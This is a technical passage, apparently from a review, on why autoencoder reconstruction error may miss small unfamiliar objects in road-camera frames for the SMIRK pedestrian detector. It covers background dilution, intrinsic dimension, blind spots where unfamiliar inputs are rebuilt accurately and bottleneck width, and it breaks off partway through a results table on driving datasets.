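The argument's premise is true, since the mean squared error gives every pixel value the same weight, 1/D. But a pixel's influence on how frames rank also depends on how much its error varies between frames. Zimek and colleagues point out that rescaling attributes amounts to weighting them, so bad scaling means bad weighting. Pixel values share one scale, but some pixels' errors vary more than others'. If the error of a hedge pixel varies ten times as much as that of an asphalt pixel, it moves the score ten times as much. The noisiest pixels therefore have the most influence on the score, which is worse than all pixels having equal influence.

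### Which pixels are irrelevant

Most of the pixels around a dog look the same as they would without it, so they are irrelevant attributes. The dog's shadow is one exception. The autoencoder may create others, because its code summarises the whole frame. A strange object can change the code and worsen the reconstruction of distant pixels. This would make part of the background relevant and help the detector, but SMIRK's engineers report no measurement of this effect.

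The relevant pixels also change with the object's position. A dog on the left of the road and the same dog on the right deviate in completely different pixels, and subspace methods are designed for this situation.

Images have a structure that most tables of data lack, because the pixels of an object lie next to one another. A frame of 752 by 480 pixels has 2^360,960 subsets of pixels, a number with more than 100,000 digits, but only about 33 billion upright rectangles. A grid of 144 windows, each 60 by 40 pixels, covers nearly the whole frame.

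### Masking depends on independent parts, not pixels

For independent attributes, the m/√d rule gives an object covering 4,000 of a frame's 360,960 pixels a separation of 6.7 standard deviations. Taken literally, the survey's simulation therefore predicts that the whole-image score finds the object easily.

The prediction changes when background errors rise and fall together. In the earlier example with correlated patches of 45 by 45 pixels, the frame behaves as though it had 178 independent parts, and the object covers about two of them. The same rule then gives 2/√178, or 0.15 standard deviations, and the object disappears among the normal frames. (The example's result was 0.37 because the error at each of the object's pixels rose by 2.5 standard deviations instead of one.)

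Masking therefore occurs in images, but the number of irrelevant pixels does not determine its strength. The conclusion that the score "cannot" separate small outliers is too strong, because De la Rosa and colleagues' classifiers still found most animals from whole-picture errors.

### A distance to a copy, not to other images

One objection to applying the survey here is that it deals mainly with distances between data points. Reconstruction error compares an image only with its own reconstruction, so it doesn't depend on telling near neighbours from far ones.

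A related effect could still occur in the scores. If the errors of all pixels were independent, normal frames would receive nearly the same score. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the scores would be less than 0.2% of their average of 0.004, and this small spread would help the detector.

Measured scores do not concentrate around their average as the surveys' account predicts. The gamma curve that Stocco and Calzana fitted to the reconstruction errors of normal driving frames has a standard deviation equal to 26% of its average.

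Irrelevant attributes remain a problem despite this objection. For a linear autoencoder, the reconstruction error is the sum of the squared deviations in every direction that the code leaves out, divided by D. A code of 1,024 numbers for a full SMIRK frame would leave out 1,081,856 directions. A small object affects some of them, while the rest add only background error.

### How many directions images vary in

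Another objection is that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so their intrinsic dimension is low. One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If a ball of radius r₁ around an image contains n₁ other images and a ball of radius r₂ contains n₂, the estimate is

m = ln(n₂/n₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

If doubling the radius takes in eight times as many images, the dimension is three.

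Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a refined version of this idea to common image collections, using each image's 3 to 20 nearest neighbours. To check the method, they generated dog pictures with a network that has 128 adjustable inputs and varied only ten of them. The dimension estimates were close to ten. Rahane and Subramanian (2020), in *Measures of Complexity for Large Scale Image Datasets*, used the same type of estimator on four collections of road scenes.

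| Collection | Content | Estimated dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22–37 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet | photographs of many kinds | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | road scenes | 11.4 | Rahane and Subramanian |
| IDD | road scenes in India | 11.9 | Rahane and Subramanian |
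| BDD | road scenes in varied weather | 13.7 | Rahane and Subramanian |
| Vistas | road scenes from cars and phones | 30.1 | Rahane and Subramanian |

The ImageNet pictures contain 150,528 values each. The Vistas figure is the least certain, because that estimate had a high variance.

All of these numbers may be much too low. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites work on how nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate dimension when data are limited. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) uses diffusion models and estimates about 130 for MNIST, at least ten times the estimates in the table. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites figures of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. However, diffusion estimates depend strongly on the type of network. Even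 if the road-scene figures are too low by a factor of 20, the true dimension is a few hundred, while a SMIRK frame has more than a million values.

Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues write in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) that most difficulties with high-dimensional data depend on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of attributes (for an image, the number of values). Zimek, the lead author of the 2012 survey, co-wrote the paper. For independent uniform values, the standard deviation of the distances between points is about 17% of their average in 12 dimensions, but only 0.06% in 1,082,880. If road scenes have an intrinsic dimension near the estimates, distances between images of them should concentrate far less than the number of values suggests.

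Pope and colleagues also tested directly whether the number of pixels makes learning harder. They trained classifiers to distinguish two breeds of dog in generated pictures. Enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels had little or no effect on the number of examples needed, but raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 at a fixed picture size increased that number. This is evidence against blaming the number of pixels itself, although it comes from classifiers rather than autoencoders.

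Even when the intrinsic dimension is low, background noise can mask an anomaly in the whole-image score. Correlation among pixels lowers the intrinsic dimension, but similar correlation among their errors keeps the background noise from averaging out. Correlation therefore weakens the case for distance concentration and strengthens the case for irrelevant attributes.

The two kinds of dimension are still not interchangeable, because the intrinsic dimension describes how the images vary, while the score depends on variation in the errors, the part of each image that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. For example, a hedge that appears in the images may add little to the collection's estimated intrinsic dimension but cause much of the variation in its errors.

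### Why night and fog are easier to detect

The surveys' account also explains why using whole frames showed promise for detecting night and fog. An outlier that deviates in every attribute becomes easier to detect as the number of attributes grows, and nightfall changes nearly every pixel.

Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, photographed scale models of towns, forests and other landscapes under a reference light and five levels of artificial night. The camera and scene moved the same way each time, so every pixel in a night image has a counterpart in the reference image. The correlation between the night and reference images was 0.99 under a full moon, 0.51 on a clear moonless night, and 0.23 on an overcast moonless night. At the darkest level, the noise was about 19 times as strong as the signal. Uniform darkening doesn't change the correlation, so even images with a correlation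 of 0.99 could differ from the reference in every pixel.

Noise also raised the estimated intrinsic dimension of the raw images from about 2 or 3 to 31–36, although the scenes were the same. A short code can't store random noise, so an autoencoder trained on daylight images should reconstruct noisy frames badly across the whole frame.

In the worked example with correlated errors, raising the error by 0.010 across the whole frame, instead of only at the object's pixels, would increase the separation from 0.37 to 33 standard deviations. A rise of 0.001 across the frame would still give a separation of more than three standard deviations.

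The surveys' account does not guarantee that reconstruction error will rise. Fog hides leaves and gravel, which are hard to copy, and a night image with little noise may be mostly smooth and black. De la Rosa and colleagues' autoencoder copied night pictures accurately for this reason. When every pixel changes, every attribute becomes relevant only if the autoencoder copies the changed pixels worse than normal ones.

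### Sorting the eight problems

Four of the eight problems that Zimek and colleagues list carry over to reconstruction errors on camera images, and two more apply weakly:

| Problem | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise attributes | yes | background errors hide the error of a small object |
| Contrast and thresholds | yes | a small object changes the score by only a few per cent |
| Bias of scores | yes | crops of different sizes are hard to compare |
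| Data snooping | yes, if a detector searches many regions | some ordinary region will have a high error by chance |
| Reference sets | weakly | the score needs no neighbours, but a crop score needs suitable training crops |
| Exponential search space | weakly | the relevant pixels lie together, so there are far fewer regions to try |
| Concentrated scores | no | the scores of normal frames vary widely |
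| Hubness | no | the score does not use neighbouring images |

Hubness and the full problem of reference sets return if a detector looks up similar training images, as Goodge and colleagues' correction does.

In the worked example, the object adds 0.00011 to the score, about 3% of the average score of 0.004. A slight change in exposure or an extra hedge in the frame could easily change the score by more. Zimek and colleagues note that measures such as AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC on one day's recordings and still need a different threshold the next day.

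**Bias of scores.** Averaging the squared error does not make crops of different sizes fully comparable, because an average over fewer independent parts varies more. With a quarter as many parts, the average's standard deviation doubles, so a single threshold causes more false alarms on small crops.

SMIRK stretches all crops to the same size, but this does not equalise their detail. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* reports higher intrinsic dimensions for images with more detail and texture, so crops of nearby pedestrians, which show more detail, probably vary in more directions than crops of distant ones. This may add to SMIRK's difficulty at close range.

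Evidence from other detectors suggests that such differences matter. Anderberg and colleagues designed a detector that accounts for local intrinsic dimension and compared it with LOF and two other standard methods on more than 800 data sets. Their detector did better overall, and its advantage tended to be larger where the local dimension varied a lot.

**Data snooping.** Suppose a detector checks each of the 144 windows in the grid and raises an alarm if any window's error exceeds its threshold. If the windows are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, 76% of normal frames would trigger an alarm. Reducing this to 1% of frames would require a rate of about one in 14,000 per window. Correlated errors make the problem less severe, but a threshold set on single windows would still be far too low for the highest error in a frame.

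### A crop as a choice of subspace

SMIRK's switch from frames to crops amounts to subspace outlier detection, where the subspace is the pixels inside YOLOv5s's bounding box. Cropping keeps the pixels that are likely to be relevant, which raises the share of relevant pixels from 1.1% to 70% in the worked example.

The object detector also avoids two of the difficulties in searching for a subspace. It finds the box using what it learned from labelled pedestrians, so SMIRK does not have to try every region. It selects regions for their resemblance to a pedestrian rather than their reconstruction error, so it does not favour regions whose errors happen to be high. This largely meets the surveys' warning against data snooping, although the detector does look at the image before choosing a region.

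As with SOD, no later step corrects a badly chosen subspace, which here means a misplaced or missing box.

The improvement that *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes after cropping is consistent with the surveys' account but does not prove it, because cropping also changes the training data and therefore the reference set.

### What the phrase gets right

The engineers are right to cite the "curse of dimensionality" if they mean that irrelevant attributes hide relevant ones. Their remark about anomalies dwarfed by the background describes this problem, which Zimek and colleagues treat as a separate part of the curse. The phrase is misleading if it means that distances become nearly equal, or that a camera frame simply has too many pixels.

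The two readings suggest different fixes. An engineer who blames the number of pixels might shrink the frames, while one who blames irrelevant attributes would remove the background from the score, as SMIRK's engineers did. By the earlier scaling rules, shrinking the frames would not improve the separation, because the object would still cover the same fraction of the frame.

Neither reading covers an autoencoder that erases both pedestrians and cones, or one that copies the strange object accurately, because in both cases the reconstruction error at the relevant pixels gives little or no usable signal.

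## Why autoencoders can rebuild things they were never shown

Reconstruction error cannot reveal an unfamiliar object that the autoencoder copies accurately, even in a tight crop. Which unfamiliar things the autoencoder can copy depends largely on the width of the bottleneck and the nonlinear functions between the layers.

### Zero error far from the data

Bouman and Heskes begin with PCA, which rebuilds a point from its position along the few directions in which the training data vary most. Suppose the normal data are pairs of numbers close to the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and PCA keeps only the direction (1, 1). It then rebuilds any point (x₁, x₂) as the nearest point on the diagonal, where both coordinates equal the average of x₁ and x₂. The mean squared error is

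(x₁ − x₂)² / 4

A normal point at (0.6, 0.5) has a reconstruction error of 0.0025. The point (100, 100) has an error of zero, although it is about 140 units away from the nearest training data. No error threshold can flag the far point without also flagging every normal point.

The general proof is short. Let the d columns of a matrix V be the directions that PCA keeps. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. PCA rebuilds a point x, written as a row of numbers measured from the mean, as xVVᵀ. Any point in the plane of these directions has the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers, and its copy is

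aVVᵀ = c(VᵀV)Vᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero for every c. One can get arbitrarily far from all the training data by starting at the edge of the data and moving outward within the plane.

A linear autoencoder has the same weakness. When its training error is as low as possible, its encoder multiplies by VC and its decoder by C⁻¹Vᵀ, where C is some invertible matrix. C and C⁻¹ cancel, leaving VVᵀ again.

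Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training images. But the proof still shows that the error measures only distance from the plane, not distance within it.

### Extrapolation and interpolation in nonlinear networks

Most image autoencoders use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear across any region where no unit switches on or off. Beyond the edge of the data there may be no more switches, in which case the network extends its last linear piece outward. For the diagonal data, the simplest ReLU autoencoder uses the same weights as a linear one, plus a constant that keeps its unit on for all normal points. The unit is also on at (100, 100), so the error there is again zero.

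Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on clusters of 100 artificial data points. They gave each point two values so that they could plot the error everywhere. Most networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. Some used sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large positive or negative inputs.

| Normal data | Units | Where the error was low outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | ReLU | well beyond the cluster, with lower errors than in much of the cluster itself |
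| Curved band | ReLU | in larger areas beyond the band |
| Two clusters | ReLU | in an area between the clusters |
| One cluster | sigmoid | hardly anywhere |
| Two clusters | sigmoid | in a strip between the clusters, with lower errors than at many normal points |

A larger network for the curved band, with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units, also extrapolated. Sigmoid units largely prevent extrapolation but not interpolation between groups, and they make deep networks harder to train.

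Autoencoders trained on images can also rebuild inputs unlike their training data. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a code of only two numbers on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from across the latent space and passed the images through the autoencoder again. One image from outside the region of the training digits resembled none of the three, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. (These must be sums over the pixels, because a mean squared error between values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.) When they trained on the digits 0 and 1, a mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

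The decoder generated these images, so they show that such blind spots exist but not that real objects fall into them. The blind spots depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and some vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. An engineer who has only normal images can't tell from those images' reconstruction errors whether a network has a blind spot. To find one, Bouman and Heskes recommend using gradient descent to search for images far from the training data that have a low reconstruction error.

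Very unusual images are less of a problem. An autoencoder with a code of d numbers can exactly reproduce at most a d-dimensional set of images, and a random image is very unlikely to be in that set. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, gave images of random pixels to autoencoders trained on digits, with codes of up to 19 numbers. The narrowest networks often returned something like a digit, and the wider ones returned a vaguer written character. Neither resembles random pixels, so the error should be high. But an image of a strange object on a road has much more in common with the training images than random pixels do.

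### Groups of normal images and the space they span

Suppose every normal image shows one pedestrian, either on the left or on the right of an otherwise constant scene, and the pedestrian's contrast varies. A linear autoencoder that can reconstruct the left figure and the right figure at any contrast can also reconstruct both at once, because it adds scaled patterns together. It therefore reconstructs images with two pedestrians perfectly, although no training image contained two.

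*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory of reconstruction failures on the difference between the union of the groups and their span. The union contains only the normal images, and the span adds every sum of images from different groups. The paper proves that a linear autoencoder that reproduces the whole union must also reproduce the whole span, so excluding the sums requires a nonlinear network.

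They compare both sets with the overlap, which contains only what all the groups have in common. The overlap lies inside the union and the union lies inside the span, so for any image s

distance(s, span) ≤ distance(s, union) ≤ distance(s, overlap)

An autoencoder that can output any image in the span of the groups gives low errors to outliers between them, while one limited to the overlap gives high errors to normal images. The reconstruction error equals an image's distance to the nearest possible output only if the network always returns that output, which real networks may not do.

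A small test with artificial data shows both failures. The normal points lie near two lines, which together span a plane.

| Network | Width of code | Average error, normal points | Average error, outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear | 1 | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The first network copies every point in the plane, and the last copies hardly any points well. The ReLU network has a slightly higher error on normal points than the first, but it separates them perfectly from the outliers.

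Yamaç and colleagues also show what a linear autoencoder discards first when its code is too narrow. With M equally common groups, variation within a single group contributes only 1/M of its variance to the data as a whole, while variation shared by all groups counts in full. Under some simplifying assumptions, the network keeps the shared variation first if

shared variance > group-specific variance / M

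With ten groups, a feature that varies in only one of them needs more than ten times the variance of a shared feature to take precedence over it in the code. A narrow code therefore tends to lose whatever distinguishes one kind of normal object from another, which raises the reconstruction error on normal images.

### Training against unwanted copies

To keep a wide code from copying outliers, Yamaç and colleagues add a term to the training loss. They take a normal image s, disturb it to get s̃, and let the network produce a copy ŝ of the disturbed image. With d as the distance between two images, the new term is

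d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

The first part pulls the copy towards the clean image, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed one. Suppose α = 1 and the disturbance moves the image by 0.2. If the copy keeps half the disturbance, it is 0.1 from each image, and both parts equal 0.1. If it keeps none of the disturbance, both parts are zero.

The researchers then froze the trained network and trained a second autoencoder on its codes in the same way. They tested the method on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with all other digits as outliers. The table shows the AUROC and the F1 score, which combines the share of outliers that the detector flags with the share of flagged images that are outliers. The threshold for F1 was the 95th percentile of the errors on normal images.

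| Configuration | Width of code | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouman and Heskes's network | 2 | 0.693 | 0.866 |
| Wider code | 9 | 0.780 | 0.893 |
| Wider code, pull only | 9 | 0.783 | 0.895 |
| Wider code, push and pull | 9 | 0.792 | 0.897 |
| The same with a second autoencoder | 9 | 0.798 | 0.909 |
| The same with masking and sparsity | 9 | 0.815 | 0.929 |

Masking hides parts of the training images, and sparsity penalises codes with many active values. About 70% of the total gain in F1 and 40% of the gain in AUROC came from widening the code from two numbers to nine. A second autoencoder without the push-and-pull term brought no improvement.

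The averages conceal large differences between digits. In a version with the second autoencoder, Yamaç and colleagues set a threshold at about the 97th percentile of the errors on normal images:

| Unfamiliar digit | Share flagged by image error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% |
| 2 | 96.5% |
| 3 | 82.7% |
| 6 | 58.1% |
| 8 | 87.6% |
| 9 | 10.1% |

The researchers attribute the result for the digit 1 to its position between the normal groups, and the network often turned a 1 into something like a 7. A 1 is also the simplest digit, so its error would probably be low anyway. A second score, computed on the codes, detected 58% of the 1s but only 5% of the 9s. Unlike Bouman and Heskes's decoded images, these digits are real images that the autoencoder copies too well.

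The gains were much larger on photographs. In 16 tests with noise, blur, rain or underwater conditions, the average AUROC rose from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder to 0.941 for the full method. The plain autoencoder copied sharp and strongly blurred photographs almost equally well, with a mean squared error of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for pixel values between 0 and 1. Push-and-pull training made the copies of sharp photographs less accurate, but strong blur now raised the error about twentyfold. The training disturbances included artificial blur and noise, but not rain or underwater conditions.

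Object classes were still harder to tell apart. With one class of CIFAR-10 as normal and the other nine as outliers, the average AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method in the comparison. For this test the researchers also used labelled outliers to choose which stage of training to keep, which developers of an alarm for unknown objects could not do. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the disturbances used in training. Training with noise and blur may therefore do little to stop an autoencoder from copying a cone.

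### Normal points that a narrow code must rebuild badly

*Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) shows that a code can be too narrow even when it has as many numbers as the data have directions of variation. Points on a circle vary in only one direction, and the angle alone identifies each one. But the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero, so a continuous encoder cannot output it. As a point travels once around the circle, its code must return to where it started, so it passes through the same values at least twice. The decoder can rebuild only one of the points that share a code, and the others get a large error.

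An autoencoder with layers of 2, 64, 1, 64 and 2 units was trained on 1,000 points spaced evenly around a circle. At one place on the circle, the reconstruction error was about 1,000 times as high as elsewhere, although nothing distinguishes that place from the rest. When one part of the circle had fewer training points, the high error moved there. It then coincided with rare data, but only because the error had to be high somewhere and added least to the total training error there.

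They also tested whether an autoencoder could find a new particle. In their simulation, 12 numbers describe each collision but vary in only five directions, so they used a code of five numbers. They trained the network without any collisions in which the combined mass of two particles fell within a certain range, then tested it on those collisions. Its errors on the excluded collisions had almost the same distribution as its errors on ordinary ones. A threshold high enough to flag only about 0.03% of ordinary collisions caught 0.07% of the excluded ones. The network had interpolated across the gap, much as Bouman and Heskes's networks did between clusters.

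Batson and colleagues expect similar obstacles wherever data involve rotation, such as images of an object from different sides. The images of a pedestrian who turns around once form a closed loop. An autoencoder with only one number for the viewing direction would inevitably reconstruct some views badly, most likely the rarest ones, and could flag a pedestrian for facing an unusual way.

Adding a second number to the code removes this obstacle in principle, because a circle fits in a plane. With two numbers, however, the circle network learned to copy every point in the plane, on the circle or not. For more complicated shapes, training often failed to find a good code even when one existed. A code of 1,024 numbers, as in SMIRK, has plenty of room for a few rotations, so forced breaks are probably a minor problem there.

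### Do autoencoders learn to copy everything?

An autoencoder that returned every input unchanged would have no training error and detect nothing. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut" and argues that common networks are prone to it. In a single layer with as many outputs as inputs, y = xw + b, training can move the weights w towards the identity matrix and the constants b towards zero. The layer then copies normal and strange inputs equally well.

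You et al. looked for this effect in images of 15 kinds of industrial products and materials. Their networks reconstructed the outputs of another trained network instead of pixels. When one network learned all 15 kinds, its training error kept falling, but its AUROC peaked and then dropped sharply. With a separate network for each kind, the AUROC kept rising as the error fell. A network seems to gain more from learning to copy any input when the normal data is more varied, so the problem may be serious for road scenes, which vary a lot.

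Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reject this explanation because it ignores the bottleneck. They consider two linear layers that reduce D numbers to a code of d numbers and expand it again. These layers can copy every input exactly only if the product of their weight matrices is the identity matrix. This gives D² equations for 2Dd unknown weights, and they conclude that exact copying is impossible if d < D/2. In fact, it is impossible for any d below D, because the product can preserve at most d independent directions.

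An autoencoder whose code is too small to copy every input can still copy a particular outlier well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders with a narrow code still rebuild some abnormal regions. Bouman and Heskes used a code of only two numbers for images of 784 pixels, partly to exclude the identical shortcut, and still found outliers that were rebuilt with almost no error. SMIRK's code is about one thirtieth the size of its crops, so its autoencoder cannot copy every possible crop, but it may well be able to copy a cone.

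Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, question the opposite assumption, that a network without a bottleneck will copy everything. They removed the bottleneck by making the code at least as long as the input, by adding skip connections that carry information around the code, or both. Their results for averages over several networks were:

| Network | CIFAR-10 against house numbers, AUROC | Clothes against digits, AUROC |
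|---|---|---|
| Narrow code | 0.696 | 0.985 |
| Wide code | 0.699 | 0.977 |
| Narrow code with skip connections | 0.849 | 0.920 |
| Wide code with skip connections | 0.838 | 0.928 |

None of these networks had learned to copy everything, since their errors still separated most outliers. Widening the code made almost no difference. The skip connections helped with the photographs and hurt with the clothes, so the results in the table are not a general reason to remove the bottleneck. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the nonlinear layers and the training procedure keep the network from learning the identity function. Batson and colleagues' circle network did learn it, and Yamaç and colleagues' plain autoencoder came close on both sharp and blurred photographs. Whether a network without an effective bottleneck copies everything seems to depend on its design and training.

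*Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still calls the shortcut a fundamental challenge, and *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) repeats You and colleagues' view that common networks are inherently prone to it. The dispute matters less than it may seem for a safety monitor, because the alarm fails if the error on the strange object is as low as on familiar ones, whether or not the network would also copy other inputs.

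### Choosing the width of the bottleneck

Cai and colleagues measured how the width of the code affects detection in two collections of chest X-rays and two of brain scans:

| Width of code | RSNA (chest), AUROC | VinDr-CXR (chest), AUROC | Brain Tumor, AUROC | BraTS2021 (brain), AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
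| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Performance peaks at a moderate code width in every collection, but that width is four numbers for the chest X-rays and 16 or 32 for the brain scans. The Brain Tumor detector would lose much of its accuracy with a code of four numbers.

According to Cai and colleagues, the ideal code contains all the information needed to describe a normal image and none about the abnormality. Training on normal images enforces only the first condition. They therefore recommend reducing the information in the code until it matches that in the normal data, most simply by narrowing the bottleneck. More varied normal images need a wider bottleneck, so images of real roads, with their range of lighting, weather and objects, would need a wider one than images of SMIRK's single country road.

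Finding the right width is hard without outliers to test on. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, found that changing the width was the most effective way to control what the code retains. It also reports that researchers still use test results to find the best width, and that nobody has developed a way to set it by measuring the information in the normal data. The reconstruction error on normal images is a poor guide, because it usually keeps falling as the code gets wider. An engineer can try several widths on known outliers, as SMIRK's engineers could have done with their cylinders, but the best width for detecting cylinders may not be the best for detecting a deer.

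### Telling an accurate copy from dilution

To find out whether dilution or an accurate copy hides a strange object, an engineer can average the error map only inside the object's outline and compare the result with the same average for familiar objects. The familiar objects should be at similar distances and have similar amounts of texture, because both affect the error. This method requires test images with known outlines, so it can diagnose a detector but not replace one.

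Suppose the error inside the outlines of familiar objects averages 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for both groups:

- If strange objects average 0.015, they stand out by five standard deviations, and the AUROC inside the outlines is above 0.999. If the whole-image score still misses them, the cause is dilution, and averaging over a smaller area should help.
- If strange objects average 0.006, they stand out by only half a standard deviation, and the AUROC is 0.64. Averaging the same error map over a smaller area can hardly improve on this, because the signal is weak even without any background.

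In the second case, the copies show whether the autoencoder has drawn both kinds of object accurately or erased both.

SMIRK's crops allow a rough version of this test. They contain little background, so dilution cannot explain much of the overlap between cylinders and pedestrians near the car. If the code is too narrow to hold the detail of nearby pedestrians, a narrower bottleneck would probably increase the overlap.

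## Scene-wide changes and strange objects in tests on road and robot cameras

If dilution is the main weakness of the whole-image score, the score should rise sharply at night or in fog but only slightly when a small object appears. Published tests on road and robot cameras partly support this. Autoencoders usually detect changes in weather and lighting, but one design failed on entirely unfamiliar scenes because it reconstructed everything accurately. Some autoencoders detected frames with vehicles almost perfectly, while others gave those frames lower errors than empty roads.

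### Weather and lighting in a driving simulator

Stocco and Calzana, with Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella, tested their monitor, SelfOracle, in the Udacity simulator for self-driving cars. Three steering networks each drove around three tracks in eight conditions. One condition was sunshine, as in the training images, and the other seven were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 drops a second. The researchers recorded 124,638 training frames in sunshine and cropped them to 200 by 66 pixels for the steering networks.

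The best autoencoder, a variational one, reached an AUROC of 0.924. This is a good result for changes that affect the whole frame, but the labels mark crashes and road departures rather than unfamiliar images. The researchers compared three-second windows shortly before such a failure with all other windows, so an alarm in thick fog counted as false if the car stayed on the road. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the measured rate was 4.6% in sunshine and 11.9% in the altered conditions. Many of the extra alarms would be correct if the test were for unfamiliar images, so 0.924 may understate how well the score detects changed weather.

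A high AUROC did not guarantee a usable threshold. The convolutional autoencoder ranked the windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but almost none of its scores rose above a threshold derived from normal driving. It predicted only 3.6% of the failures at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting.

Later researchers have used SelfOracle as a baseline. *MarMot* (2023) compares its own monitor for driving networks with four of SelfOracle's autoencoders. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tests SelfOracle's variational autoencoder, with a code of only two numbers, on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures happened in severe weather or darkness, and others in milder rain, fog or snow without strong changes in brightness. The rest happened in sunshine because the steering network was faulty.

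The table gives recall (the share of failures that the monitor predicted) and the F3 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that were correct and gives recall more weight. The last column gives results for a monitor that measures how much ten separately trained steering networks disagree.

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle, recall | SelfOracle, F3 | Ten networks, F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
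| Severe weather or darkness | 95% | 92 | 87 |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | 84% | 76 | 93 |
| Faulty steering network in sunshine | 57% | 57 | 95 |

SelfOracle did best where the picture changed most. Both kinds of weather affect the whole frame, so the difference in its results probably reflects how strongly the pixels change, not how many change. SelfOracle beat the ten networks only in severe conditions, where an ensemble of 50 networks scored 100.

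In sunshine, the autoencoder predicted 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. The reconstruction error may have risen so late because a faulty steering network doesn't affect how familiar the camera images are until it has steered the car into an unusual position, close to leaving the road.

### The same streets in other seasons

In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) used Synthia, a collection of computer-generated street videos that repeats its sequences in different seasons, weather and light. They trained on 2,392 frames of 1,280 by 768 pixels, all at dawn. They tested on two other sequences, with 1,775 frames at dawn and 13,921 in ten other conditions, including night, fog, rain and winter. Since the sequences were largely the same in all conditions, this test separates the effects of weather and location better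 than most.

They built their detector from a trained segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, rather than from an ordinary autoencoder. They froze the network's weights and trained a second decoder to rebuild the image from the network's internal features. These features contain a third as many numbers as the image, so the bottleneck is much wider than SMIRK's.

They measured the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a drop of 10 decibels means a tenfold increase in mean squared error. Most dawn frames scored between 18 and 22 decibels, or mean squared errors of 0.016 to 0.006 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Frames from other conditions mostly scored between 13 and 20 decibels, or 0.050 to 0.010. Because the two ranges overlapped, a single frame's score was often not enough to identify its group, even though the whole image had changed.

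Averaging over 50 consecutive frames separated the groups completely. But if the 50-frame sequences do not overlap, the dawn frames provide only about 35 averages, which is a small sample for claiming perfect separation. At the videos' five frames a second, 50 frames take ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. That delay is acceptable for detecting nightfall but far too long for detecting a dog on the road.

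The reconstruction error was also a poor guide to the segmentation network's accuracy. The network was much less accurate outside the dawn frames, but among those other frames its accuracy tended to fall slightly as the reconstruction improved. An engineer could use the error to detect a change of conditions, but not to judge how much harm the change does.

### Unfamiliar places and an autoencoder that copied them

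Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, also attached an image decoder to a frozen network, here one that estimates distances from a single camera image. They trained the decoder on KITTI, a collection of road scenes from Germany, at 640 by 192 pixels. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute error among the three colour channels, then averaged these errors over the frame.

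They tested 652 KITTI images against 300 images from each of three unfamiliar sources: indoor rooms, roads in India, and computer-generated roads. All of these differ from KITTI across most or all of the frame. The columns show the AUROC for two depth networks, Monodepth2 and MonoViT:

| Decoder and unfamiliar images | Monodepth2 | MonoViT |
|---|---|---|
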